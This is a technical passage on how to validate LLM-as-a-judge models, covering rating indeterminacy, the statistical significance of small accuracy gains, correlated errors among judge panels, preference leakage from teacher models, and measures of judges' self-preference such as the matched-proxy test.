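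In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) used an existing set of toxicity ratings to show how much measured agreement can depend on an assumption about which other answers raters would have accepted. Raters could call a comment toxic, very toxic, or "not toxic or hard to say". Guerdan and colleagues varied how many of the raters who chose the last option were assumed to also accept "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human decision to allow or block a comment 61% of the time, and Mistral Small matched it 6% of the time. If 40% would have, Sonnet matched it 42% of the time and Mistral Small 100% of the time. The recorded ratings were identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which assumption is true.

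*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proposes having raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable, instead of choosing just one. The final version reports tests of nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected with single-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with the fuller labels.

For pairs of answers, the simplest change is to offer raters a third option, "either is reasonable". In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete set. With the third option, the developer can count a verdict as correct if most raters accept it. Items on which most raters accept both answers can't distinguish between the two checkpoints, so they should not count towards the sample size.

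Groups of raters may also differ, for instance because some value brevity over completeness. Omar and colleagues looked for such differences in safety ratings of chatbot conversations by raters from 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all the raters were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. If the standard is meant to serve several groups, the developer needs at least three raters from each.

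### The case of Self-Rewarding Language Models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) is the best-known early paper to claim that a model can become a better judge by training on its own grades. It used Llama 2 70B, which is now long out of date, but later work still follows the paper's design.

Yuan and colleagues first trained a baseline model on 3,200 answers written by people, from a public collection called Open Assistant. They then drew on the same collection to add 1,630 examples of judging. The baseline wrote these judgements, and the researchers kept those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

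In the self-training rounds that followed, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a scale of 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a training pair. The process was not entirely self-contained, because the researchers used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training in each round.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" tested the model's judging on held-out Open Assistant answers that people had ranked, counting how often the model's scores put a pair of answers in the same order as the human rankings did.

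| Judge | Added training | Pairs in the human order | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,200 human-written answers | 65.1% | 0.253 |
| Iteration 1 | 1,630 judging examples | 78.7% | 0.279 |
| Iteration 2 | 3,964 pairs graded by iteration 1 | 80.4% | 0.331 |
| Iteration 3 | 6,942 pairs graded by iteration 2 | 81.7% | 0.349 |

Most of the improvement, 13.6 points, came before any self-training, from examples that Yuan and colleagues had checked against human rankings. The two rounds of self-training together added 3.0 points. Other measures were mixed in the last round. The model reproduced the full human order on 14.3% of prompts, the same as in the round before, and the share of its perfect scores that went to people's favourite answer fell from 44.3% to 43.2%.

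The prompt mattered far more than the self-training. When the prompt asked the baseline to choose one of five described quality levels, it put only 26.6% of pairs in the human order. When the prompt added a point for each criterion the answer met, the same model reached 65.1%. The first figure is far below chance, probably in part because the model gave many pairs equal scores, which can't match a human ranking. Ties don't fully explain it, since the scores also correlated negatively with the human ranks. The gain during self-training could also come partly from the model using more of the scale and so producing fewer ties. Reporting ties separately would show whether it did.

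### Whether three points is a real gain

The test set had 541 examples. If each is a single answer, and each prompt had 2.85 ranked answers on average, there were about 190 prompts and roughly 500 pairs. For two independent samples of 500, the standard error of the difference between 78.7% and 81.7% is

√(0.787 × 0.213 / 500 + 0.817 × 0.183 / 500) = 0.025

The 95% interval is therefore about ±5 points, so the 3.0-point gain could plausibly be anything from a 2-point loss to an 8-point improvement.

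This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because all the judges graded the same pairs. A paired test would usually be more precise, but it needs a figure that Yuan and colleagues did not report: the share of pairs on which exactly one of the two judges is right. If that share is *d*, the standard error becomes

√((*d* − 0.03²) / 500)

| Pairs on which exactly one judge is right | 95% interval for the gain |
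|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 to 4.9 points |
| 10% | 0.2 to 5.8 points |
| 20% | −0.9 to 6.9 points |

The gain is distinguishable from zero if *d* is below about 12%. Two checkpoints from the same training run could have a *d* that low, but the published totals are not enough to tell.

The calculation is too optimistic in another respect, because pairs from the same prompt are not independent. In the worst case, the 500 pairs carry only as much information as 190 independent ones. With *d* at 10%, the interval then widens from ±2.8 to ±4.5 points and includes zero again. Resampling whole prompts instead of pairs gives an interval that accounts for this dependence.

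Randomness in the judges' grades adds to *d* without adding any information. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how inconsistent a judge's ratings are between runs on several text-generation tasks. Grading every item several times and averaging, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces the effect of this randomness. Running the old judge twice also helps, because it shows how often that judge disagrees with itself. If the old and new judges disagree with each other no more often than that, training has probably changed very little.

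A developer can use the same formula to choose a sample size in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of three points, a developer needs about 860 independent pairs if *d* is 10% and about 1,730 if it is 20%. The papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed typically used 170 items. With that many items, an unpaired comparison of two judges that are each about 80% accurate has an interval of about ±8.5 points.

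### High agreement from a lenient judge

When a judge passes or fails single answers, agreement can rise because it has become more lenient. Suppose people pass 85 of 100 answers. A judge passes 75 and agrees with people on 80:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 70 | 5 |
| Judge fails | 15 | 10 |

By chance, the judge and people would agree on 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 67.5% of answers. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675), or about 0.38. Now suppose training turns this judge into one that passes everything. It catches none of the 15 bad answers, down from ten, but it agrees with people on 85 answers, five more than before. Chance agreement is also 85%, so kappa falls to zero.

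In one dataset that Calderon and colleagues studied, experts had rated the factual consistency of machine-written summaries from 1 to 5, and 89% of the ratings were 5. A judge that always answered 5 would match 89% of the labels, and would also pass the alternative annotator test, because nearly every item would be a tie. Of the six models they tried, Mistral 7B did at least as well as a left-out expert on 87% of items, while the others did so on around 45%. It was the only model that gave 5 about as often as the experts did. But across all four qualities that the experts rated, its scores correlated at only 0.12 with theirs, the lowest of the six.

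They fix this by weighting items so that each label counts equally overall. In the example above, the old judge is right on 70 of the 85 good answers and 10 of the 15 bad ones, which averages 75%. The judge that passes everything gets 100% and 0%, an average of 50%. Reporting the two rates separately is better still, because it shows which kind of mistake has changed.

Raw agreement and kappa can't be compared across different grading scales. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B grade school students' short science answers in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*. When the model could only mark answers right or wrong, it matched the human labels 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. With five categories, it matched them 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.34. It was also generally more lenient than the human graders, often giving partial credit to irrelevant answers.

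### Where agreement with people misleads

A gain on answers by unrelated authors, in a blind test with enough items, is good evidence that a judge now agrees with people more, but weaker evidence that it has become more skilled, because people and models share some tastes. These probably include a preference for long answers. Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to get higher ratings, and their model's average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters between the first and third iterations. If raters also overrate long answers, a judge that increasingly favors length will agree with them more often.

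More raters won't help with this, since they may all share the same bias. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a judge shares with people. A developer can instead repeat the comparison on pairs of answers that are nearly equal in length, so that length can't decide the verdict. A gain that disappears on those pairs probably reflected taste rather than better grading. For questions with checkable answers, the developer can also replace the human labels with the correct answers.

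Test labels can also come from the same source as the training data. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, Open Assistant supplied the writing examples, the judging examples and the test. The writing examples were answers that its raters had ranked first, so the model learned to write like the answers those raters preferred. The better answer in the test was therefore probably also the one more like the model's own writing. Under these conditions, a growing taste weight would look like a small improvement. The results don't show whether this happened. A second test set with different prompts, writers and raters would help check. If the gain appears only on the first set, the judge has learned the preferences of one source.

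Finally, a judge's overall accuracy can rise even when it gets worse at grading answers by one kind of author. If people wrote the better answer in 15% of the test pairs and models wrote it in the rest, a new judge that loses 15 points on the smaller group and gains 4 on the larger one gains about 1 point overall. Reporting accuracy separately for each group reveals the loss only if the groups are large enough. In a set of 500 pairs, the smaller group has only 75. If exactly one of the two judges, old or new, is right on a fifth of those, the interval for the change is about ±10 points, which is narrow enough to detect a loss of 15 points but not one of 5.

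## Comparing the judge with other model judges

Many developers check a judge against other model judges instead of people, because this is cheap and needs no reference labels. For example, the paper on Meta-Rewarding, a later form of self-training, compared its judge's verdicts with GPT-4's. If a newer checkpoint agrees with other judges more often than the older one did, that is good evidence of better judging only if the judges make their mistakes independently, and recent measurements show that they mostly don't.

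### The case for agreement

Suppose two judges pick the better of two answers with probabilities *p* and *q*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the other judge is right 80% of the time, the agreement rate is 0.2 + 0.6*p*. It rises from 68% to 74% when the judge's own accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and only better judging can raise it. Consensus would also be strong evidence, because if three such judges, each 80% accurate, all chose the same answer, they would be right 98% of the time.

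Researchers often treat agreement among model judges as evidence that the grading is sound. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of models on legal tasks at the level of a magistrate, four judges ranked the tested models almost identically. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 when all the rankings match, was 0.984, and the researchers suggest that the judges were responding to real differences in quality. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) treats 89.4% average agreement among three "independent" judges as evidence of reliability. But two were Llama 4 models from the same company, and the third, GPT-4o-mini, had written the answers.

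Disagreement between model judges can point to answers that are hard to grade. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people and two model judges graded answers to riddles. When the models disagreed about whether an answer was correct, people also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the models agreed. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct, because judges can share a mistake.

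### Nine judges that count as two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often they do. The panel's nine models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They classified 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets (MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI), where a typical task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each item was the majority choice of 100 people. The panel also picked the better answer in 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a public test for judges.

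Kohli recorded each judge's verdict on each item as an error or not, then calculated the correlation between the errors of every two judges. The average correlation, ρ, gives the number of effective votes in a panel of *n* judges:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling. If one judge's error has variance s², the average of *n* independent errors has variance s²/n. A correlation of ρ between the errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which has the same effect as using fewer independent judges. On RewardBench, ρ was 0.440, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.440) = 1.99 votes. On the three language-inference datasets, ρ was between 0.328 and 0.391, which gives 2.48 to 2.18 votes. Adding judges hardly helps, because the number of effective votes can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.3 when ρ is 0.44.

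The formula works best when all pairs of judges are about equally correlated, but on MNLI the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli therefore checked the result with a method that doesn't need this assumption, which divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. For nine judges, that eigenvalue is 1 if their errors are independent and 9 if they are identical. On MNLI it was 4.17, so the panel counted as 9 / 4.17 = 2.16 votes, close to the formula's 2.18.

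Shared errors made consensus much less reliable. On MNLI, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for the majority in a simulation with independent errors. On RewardBench, the best single judge was more accurate than the panel, at 95.5% to 92.7%.

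Ambiguous sentences don't explain the result, although some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of them. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still counted as only 2.67 votes.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data for online shops, used 21 judge configurations that counted as about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every judge in it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) points out that the formula for effective votes describes how much information an average contains and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

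### Why good judges share mistakes

Better models seem to be less independent of one another. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together counted as only 1.41 independent votes. Across the six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07.

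Earlier studies also found that models' errors grow more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models.

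The correlation among leading models on RewardBench could come from hard questions that every model gets wrong, but it barely changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. They measured difficulty by how well small models performed, so the adjustment may miss questions that are hard only for large models. The cause of the correlation is still unknown.

Similar errors also affect judges' grades. Goel and colleagues measure similarity with the formula for Cohen's kappa, but they define expected agreement as the agreement that two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. For a choice between two answers, expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), as above. Their full measure, CAPA, also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

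They had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). Kim and colleagues suggest that this happens because a judge marks a mistake as correct when it would make the same mistake itself. The evidence is only correlational, since nobody has yet shown how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

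### Judges that favour models trained on their data

A judge from another company can also be related to the model it grades. Developers often train one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher), and the student picks up some of the teacher's style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether teachers favour their own students. Three teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers compare the students' answers.

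Their leakage score measures the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers. Suppose each teacher prefers its own student 60% of the time and the other's 40%. Each student's average win rate is then 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so the leakage score is 20%.

| Pair of teachers | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
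| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score uses no reference labels, so it can't show which teacher is misjudging. A score near zero could mean that neither teacher favours its student, or that the two teachers have similar tastes.

The effect was weaker when the judges were less closely related to the teachers. The score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the researchers replaced the judges with close relatives of the teachers, and to 2.8% with older relatives. The score also depended on the training method, and was 5.2% when the teachers supplied only preferences between answers instead of text to imitate.

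The teachers did no better than chance at recognising their students' answers. But in a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. These results support treating taste as a preference for familiar text rather than for authors the judge recognises.

A developer can't always tell which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. Training from a shared starting point also makes judges' errors more alike. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in random seed, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

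### Comparing relatives with strangers

Other judges are still useful if the developer knows which of them are likely to share the new checkpoint's taste. None of these studies compares two checkpoints of one judge, but together they suggest the following procedure:

1. **Choose two groups of judges.** Relatives include models from the same family and models trained on the judge's output. Strangers come from other developers, with no known shared training data. At least one stranger should be a smaller model, since small and leading models share few errors, but it must do clearly better than chance on the task.
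2. **Have every judge grade the fixed pool of answers.** Pairs with an answer by any of the other judges, or by a known student of any judge, now also belong outside the main comparison.
3. **Count shared errors.** On items with labels from people or checkable answers, count how often each checkpoint and each other judge are both wrong.
4. **Compare the changes.** Calculate how much agreement rose between the old checkpoint and the new one, separately for relatives, strangers and people.

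The number of test pairs, not the number of votes, determines how precise the results are. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote from ten judges as independent evidence, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each pair once.

In this invented example, people labeled 1,000 test pairs, and the old judge, a sibling model and an unrelated judge are each right on 80% of them. The table compares two possible new checkpoints. One has drifted toward the taste it shares with its sibling, and the other has improved while its errors correlate as strongly as before with those of the other judges.

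| | Old judge | New judge, drifted | New judge, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the sibling | 76% | 86% | 80% |
| Agreement with the unrelated judge | 72% | 72% | 77% |
| Agreement with people | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Errors shared with the sibling | 80 | 130 | 50 |

Agreement with the sibling rises in both cases, but it rises more for the judge that has drifted, so a developer who looked only at this number would choose the wrong checkpoint.

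In the simplest version of the drift, the new judge changes its verdict on 100 of 1,000 pairs, and every new verdict matches its sibling's. This raises agreement with the sibling by 10 points. Fifty of the changes correct an error and fifty introduce one, so agreement with people doesn't change. The 95% interval for the change in agreement with people is about ±2 points, so a large hidden improvement is unlikely.

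The number of errors the judge shares with its sibling is more informative than the percentage of the judge's errors that the sibling also makes. That percentage rises from 40% to 65% when the judge drifts, but it also rises to 50% when the judge improves, because the remaining errors tend to be on items that are hard for both models. The similarity measure from Goel and colleagues also distinguishes drift from improvement. The judge's similarity to its sibling starts at 0.25, rises to 0.56 with drift, and stays almost level, at 0.23, with improvement.

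Rising agreement with unrelated models is better evidence that a judge is improving than rising agreement with related ones, but it isn't proof. Żatuchin's re-analysis found that many models share a preference for model-written text, and a judge that drifts toward that preference will also agree more with unrelated models. A judge that becomes more capable may also start making errors that are common among capable models, and the added agreement would make a real improvement look larger than it is.

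Judges from different companies can also be too lenient in the same way. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) removed part of the user's last message from medical conversations and had four models from four companies judge whether the replies handled the gap safely. The judges agreed moderately well with each other. On 50 of the replies, they accepted between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. How lenient the judges were depends on which clinician is right, and more agreement among the judges would not have settled that.

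Rising agreement with other judges therefore can't show on its own whether a judge has improved or drifted. To tell the difference, the developer needs known correct answers or human labels for at least some of the items. If a panel of models supplies the reference labels instead, the errors those models share will end up in the labels.

### Agreement with itself

A judge's agreement with itself is even easier to measure. The developer can run the judge several times on the same pairs, or swap the order of the answers and count how often the verdict changes. Both checks measure reliability, not correctness.

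*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored at least 0.95 for agreement across repeated runs, where 1 is perfect, but they were consistently biased by the order of the answers. When shown every pair in both orders, Qwen chose the answer in one particular position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 63%, while an unbiased judge would do so 50% of the time.

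Swapping the order of the two answers exposes a judge's position bias but not its taste. A judge that always picks its own answer gives the same verdict on every run and in both orders, so it passes the checks for consistency and position bias.

One judge can be more consistent than another but less accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave an answer the same score in all three runs 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but Llama's scores correlated less with human ratings.

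Consistency is still worth measuring, because noise lowers agreement with every other judge. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that Qwen 3, the most consistent of three judges on a test of chatbot answers, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Suppose a judge's usual verdict matches another judge's on 80% of pairs, but the judge randomly reverses 10% of its verdicts. Measured agreement is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. If training removes the reversals, agreement rises by six points without any change in the judge's usual verdicts.

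### When agreement falls

Falling agreement is just as ambiguous. The new judge may be noisier, may have drifted toward a taste the other judges don't share, or may have stopped making mistakes the others still make. In the example above, suppose the new judge corrects all 80 errors the old judge shared with the sibling and changes nothing else. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, while its agreement with the sibling falls from 76% to 68%.

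A judge that often disagrees with better ones can also add information. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) used labelled examples to learn how much weight to give each judge in large panels. On all four benchmarks, the full panel estimated the probability of the correct verdict better than the five most accurate judges did. In a choice between two answers, a judge that is right only 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the developer can reverse its verdicts, but only if labels have shown that it is usually wrong.

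Lower correlation between judges' errors isn't a reliable sign of progress either. Hossain and colleagues kept ten judges' verdicts fixed and reversed some of the reference labels so that the errors were concentrated in one group of judges. With 20% of the labels reversed, the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. But verdicts with at least three-quarters of the votes were right 79% of the time, compared with 90% when only 5% of the labels were reversed.

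The quickest way to find out why agreement has changed is to have people label only the pairs on which the old and new judges give different verdicts. As in the test that can stop early, the other pairs don't affect the difference in accuracy. In the examples here, people would label 80 or 100 pairs instead of 1,000. If the new judge is right on all 80, it has improved, but if it is right on 50 of the 100, it has only moved closer to its sibling.

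## Testing whether the judge favours its own answers

If a new checkpoint has changed many verdicts without getting more of them right, it may have come to favour its own writing more. A developer can test for this by having the judge compare its own answers with another model's. A judge may pick its own answer because that answer is better, because it can't tell which is better, or because it favours its own work, and the simplest measures don't separate these reasons. Better measures account for answer quality, and the matched-proxy test also accounts for questions that the judge can't grade well.

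### Win rates and rankings

The raw win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer. It rises when the judge's writing improves, and it can hide self-preference when the judge's answers are weak. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers 0.73 places higher than the other judges did, even though it ranked them above only 30.2% of the competing answers. Its answers were among the weakest in the study. In the simulated consultations, its win rate fell from 72.6% after two turns to 29.9% after eight as its transcripts got worse relative to the others, but it ranked them higher than the other judges did at every length.

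Comparing how a model ranks its own answers with how other judges rank them is more informative than the win rate. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues take the average rank given by the seven other judges and subtract the rank given by the model that wrote it. Every judge ranks the same answer, so its quality largely cancels out.

The rank difference still depends on how far the judge's own answers can rise. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 2.94 places higher than the other judges did, and Claude Opus 5 only 0.97 places higher, yet Opus may favour itself just as strongly. The other judges already ranked Opus's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one place. Similarly, if a checkpoint learns to write better, its rank difference can fall even if its taste stays the same, because its answers have less room to rise.

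### Differences from reference labels

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare the judge's verdicts with reference labels. Their DBG score (the difference between a biased judge and a "gold" one) is:

DBG score = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which the reference label does

For example, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers when comparing them with those of Llama 3.1 70B. It chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, but they were better 54.5% of the time according to the reference labels, so the score is −2.2 points.

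The labels came from three other models. On 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models, the larger model's answer was preferred in 66% of the labels and 63% of the human verdicts, but the labels matched the human verdicts on only 74 pairs. The percentages were close because most of the disagreements cancelled out. Errors can also cancel out in the DBG score, where a judge that wrongly picks its own answer ten times and wrongly rejects it ten times scores zero.

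The score also shrinks as the gap in quality grows. *Beyond the Surface* models a judge as picking its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the answer's advantage in quality, b is the judge's bias and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). Suppose b is 0.5. If the answers are equally good, the judge picks its own 62% of the time instead of 50%, so the score is 12 points. If training raises δ to 2 and leaves b unchanged, the judge picks its own 92% of the time instead of 88%, so the score is 4 points. Better writing has cut the score by about two-thirds, although the judge is as biased as before.

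A judge that can't grade at all can seem to favour its own answers. Suppose its answers are better in 8% of pairs and it chooses by coin flip. It then picks its own answer 50% of the time and scores 42 points (50 minus 8), even though it has no preference for its own answers. This may explain why *Beyond the Surface* found a score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and only 2.1 for the 14B version, and concluded that larger models are less biased.

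### Earned and unearned self-preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues avoid the cancelling by separating a judge's justified choices from its mistakes. They use only pairs in which exactly one answer is correct and calculate two figures:

- **Earned share:** of the pairs in which the judge picks its own answer, the share in which that answer is correct.
- **Unearned rate:** of the pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong, the share in which the judge picks it anyway.

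On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had an earned share of 97% and an unearned rate of 86%. Both figures can be high because the model was seldom wrong. For example, if its answer is correct in 95 of 100 pairs, it might pick its own answer in all 95 and in four of the five pairs where it is wrong. It would then be correct in 95 of the 99 pairs where it picked itself, an earned share of 96%.

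The earned share therefore mostly reflects how well the judge writes. For the judge that always picks its own answer, this share would rise from 55% to 80% between the two checkpoints in the earlier example, while the unearned rate would stay at 100%.

The unearned rate is the better measure of bias, but it depends on which questions the judge gets wrong. A model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise a correct solution, even when the wrong answer beside it came from another model. As a checkpoint improves, the questions it still gets wrong are likely to be harder, so its unearned rate can rise without any change in taste. Chen, Wei and colleagues found higher unearned rates in more accurate models, most clearly on mathematics and factual questions. Those results alone don't show whether the stronger models favoured their own answers more or were failing on harder questions.

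### Adjusting for quality with a regression

Spiliopoulou and colleagues use human scores in a regression to separate a judge's bonus for its own answers from the quality of those answers. The regression handles both single scores and graded differences. Each judge has its own slope (the points it gives for each point of human score), so the regression doesn't mistake a judge that is more sensitive to quality for one that favours good writers. It also includes a separate family bonus for answers by other models from the same developer.

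Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people scored each answer on the criteria. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and judges from the GPT and Claude families also favoured other models from their own family. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially for faithfulness to the source, where people saw little difference between the models. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. Two leading models' scores differed by 0.02, about as much as favouring its own answers raised a judge's score for itself.

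The estimate's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the human scores. Suppose random error makes up 30% of the variation in those scores among answers from the same source. The regression then attributes only 70% of a real difference in quality to quality, and the rest to favouritism. If training improves the judge's answers by 0.10 and the true slope is 1, the estimated bonus rises by 0.03, more than the 0.02 gap above, even though the judge's taste hasn't changed. Having more raters score each answer reduces this error.

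The regression also assumes that judges and people give the same weight to other features, such as length. If a judge rewards length more than people do but writes short answers, the lower scores it gives short answers can hide the bonus it gives its own. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked this by adding length to the regression, which barely changed their estimates. A developer can do the same for any feature that training may have changed, such as headings or bullet points.

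### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only equally good answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts on a 0 to 10 scale. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones, in both orders.

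Their measure of self-preference is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times, minus a baseline. The baseline is the share in which the judge picks a target model's answer over an equal answer by another model, with neither answer its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target's in 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3% and the target's in 42.2%, a self-preference of −22.9 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured the others and three showed no clear preference.

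It is less certain that the pairs are equal than the small margin suggests. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, people agreed with 79.8% of the decisions about whether a pair was equal. If the judge's answer is slightly better in many of the "equal" pairs, some of its apparent self-preference is the judge correctly choosing the better answer.

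The baseline also doesn't remove general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues meant it to. Each baseline pair appears twice, with each answer as the target once, so any preference between the two cancels out, leaving half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. If the judge writes long answers, the measure therefore counts its preference for them as self-preference. This is acceptable for detecting drift, which includes tastes of this kind, but it doesn't show that the judge favours its own answers because it wrote them.

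A new checkpoint can seem to favour its own answers more merely because its verdicts are more consistent. Suppose a judge picks its own answer in 60% of the pairs where its verdict stays the same after the order is swapped. If half of its verdicts stay the same, the measure is 30% − 25% = 5 points. If 90% do, it is 54% − 45% = 9 points. In the extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B had a baseline of 0.7%, which means it reversed nearly every verdict when the order changed, so its score of almost zero is weak evidence of its taste. A developer should therefore also report the judge's preference for its own answers among the consistent verdicts.

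### The matched-proxy test

The matched-proxy test of Roytburg and colleagues checks whether a judge that wrongly prefers its own answer would make the same mistake about another model's answer. On a question where the judge's answer is worse than a rival's, the test replaces the judge's answer with a proxy, which is another model's answer that is also worse than the rival's. The judge didn't write the proxy, so if it prefers the proxy to the rival's answer, authorship can't be the reason.

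The test works as follows:

1. Have the judge compare its own answer with the rival's in both orders, and average the probabilities it gives to choosing its own. Call the result *s*(own).
2. Keep the questions on which the reference label prefers the rival. The average of *s*(own) on these questions is the judge's unearned self-preference.
3. For each of these questions, find answers by other models that the label also ranks below the same rival's answer.
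4. Have the judge compare each proxy with the rival's answer in the same way. If there are several proxies, average the results. Call this *s*(proxy).
5. Subtract, question by question, and average:

excess = average of [*s*(own) − *s*(proxy)]

Each difference comes from a single question, so its difficulty largely cancels out. A paired *t*-test divides the excess by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. The null hypothesis is that the judge favours its own worse answers no more than the proxies.

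Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, 89.6% of the judges' unearned preference for their own answers also appeared when the judge had not written the answer. So most of what the earlier tests counted as favouritism was a general failure to recognise the better answer.

The exact figure depends on the averaging method. It is the plain mean over 50 combinations of judge and dataset, without the four on news summaries, so small samples count as much as large ones. When a judge favours the proxies over its own answers, the reduction exceeds 100%, which raises the mean. Capping each reduction at 100% gives about 85%, so the conclusion holds.

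The significance counts also need a small correction. Roytburg and colleagues state that 51% of the results stay significant and 44% show no self-preference or a negative one. In their full results, 28 of 54 combinations (52%) stay significant at the 5% level, and 21 (39%) show self-preference at or below zero. For MATH500, they report 5 of 11 models at or below zero in the text, but their full results show 7. Even if no judge favoured itself, two or three of the 54 tests could reach significance by chance.

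### What remains after the correction

Some self-preference survives the test. It is clearest for the Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about factual knowledge:

| Judge | Preference for its own wrong answers | Preference for proxies | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 points |
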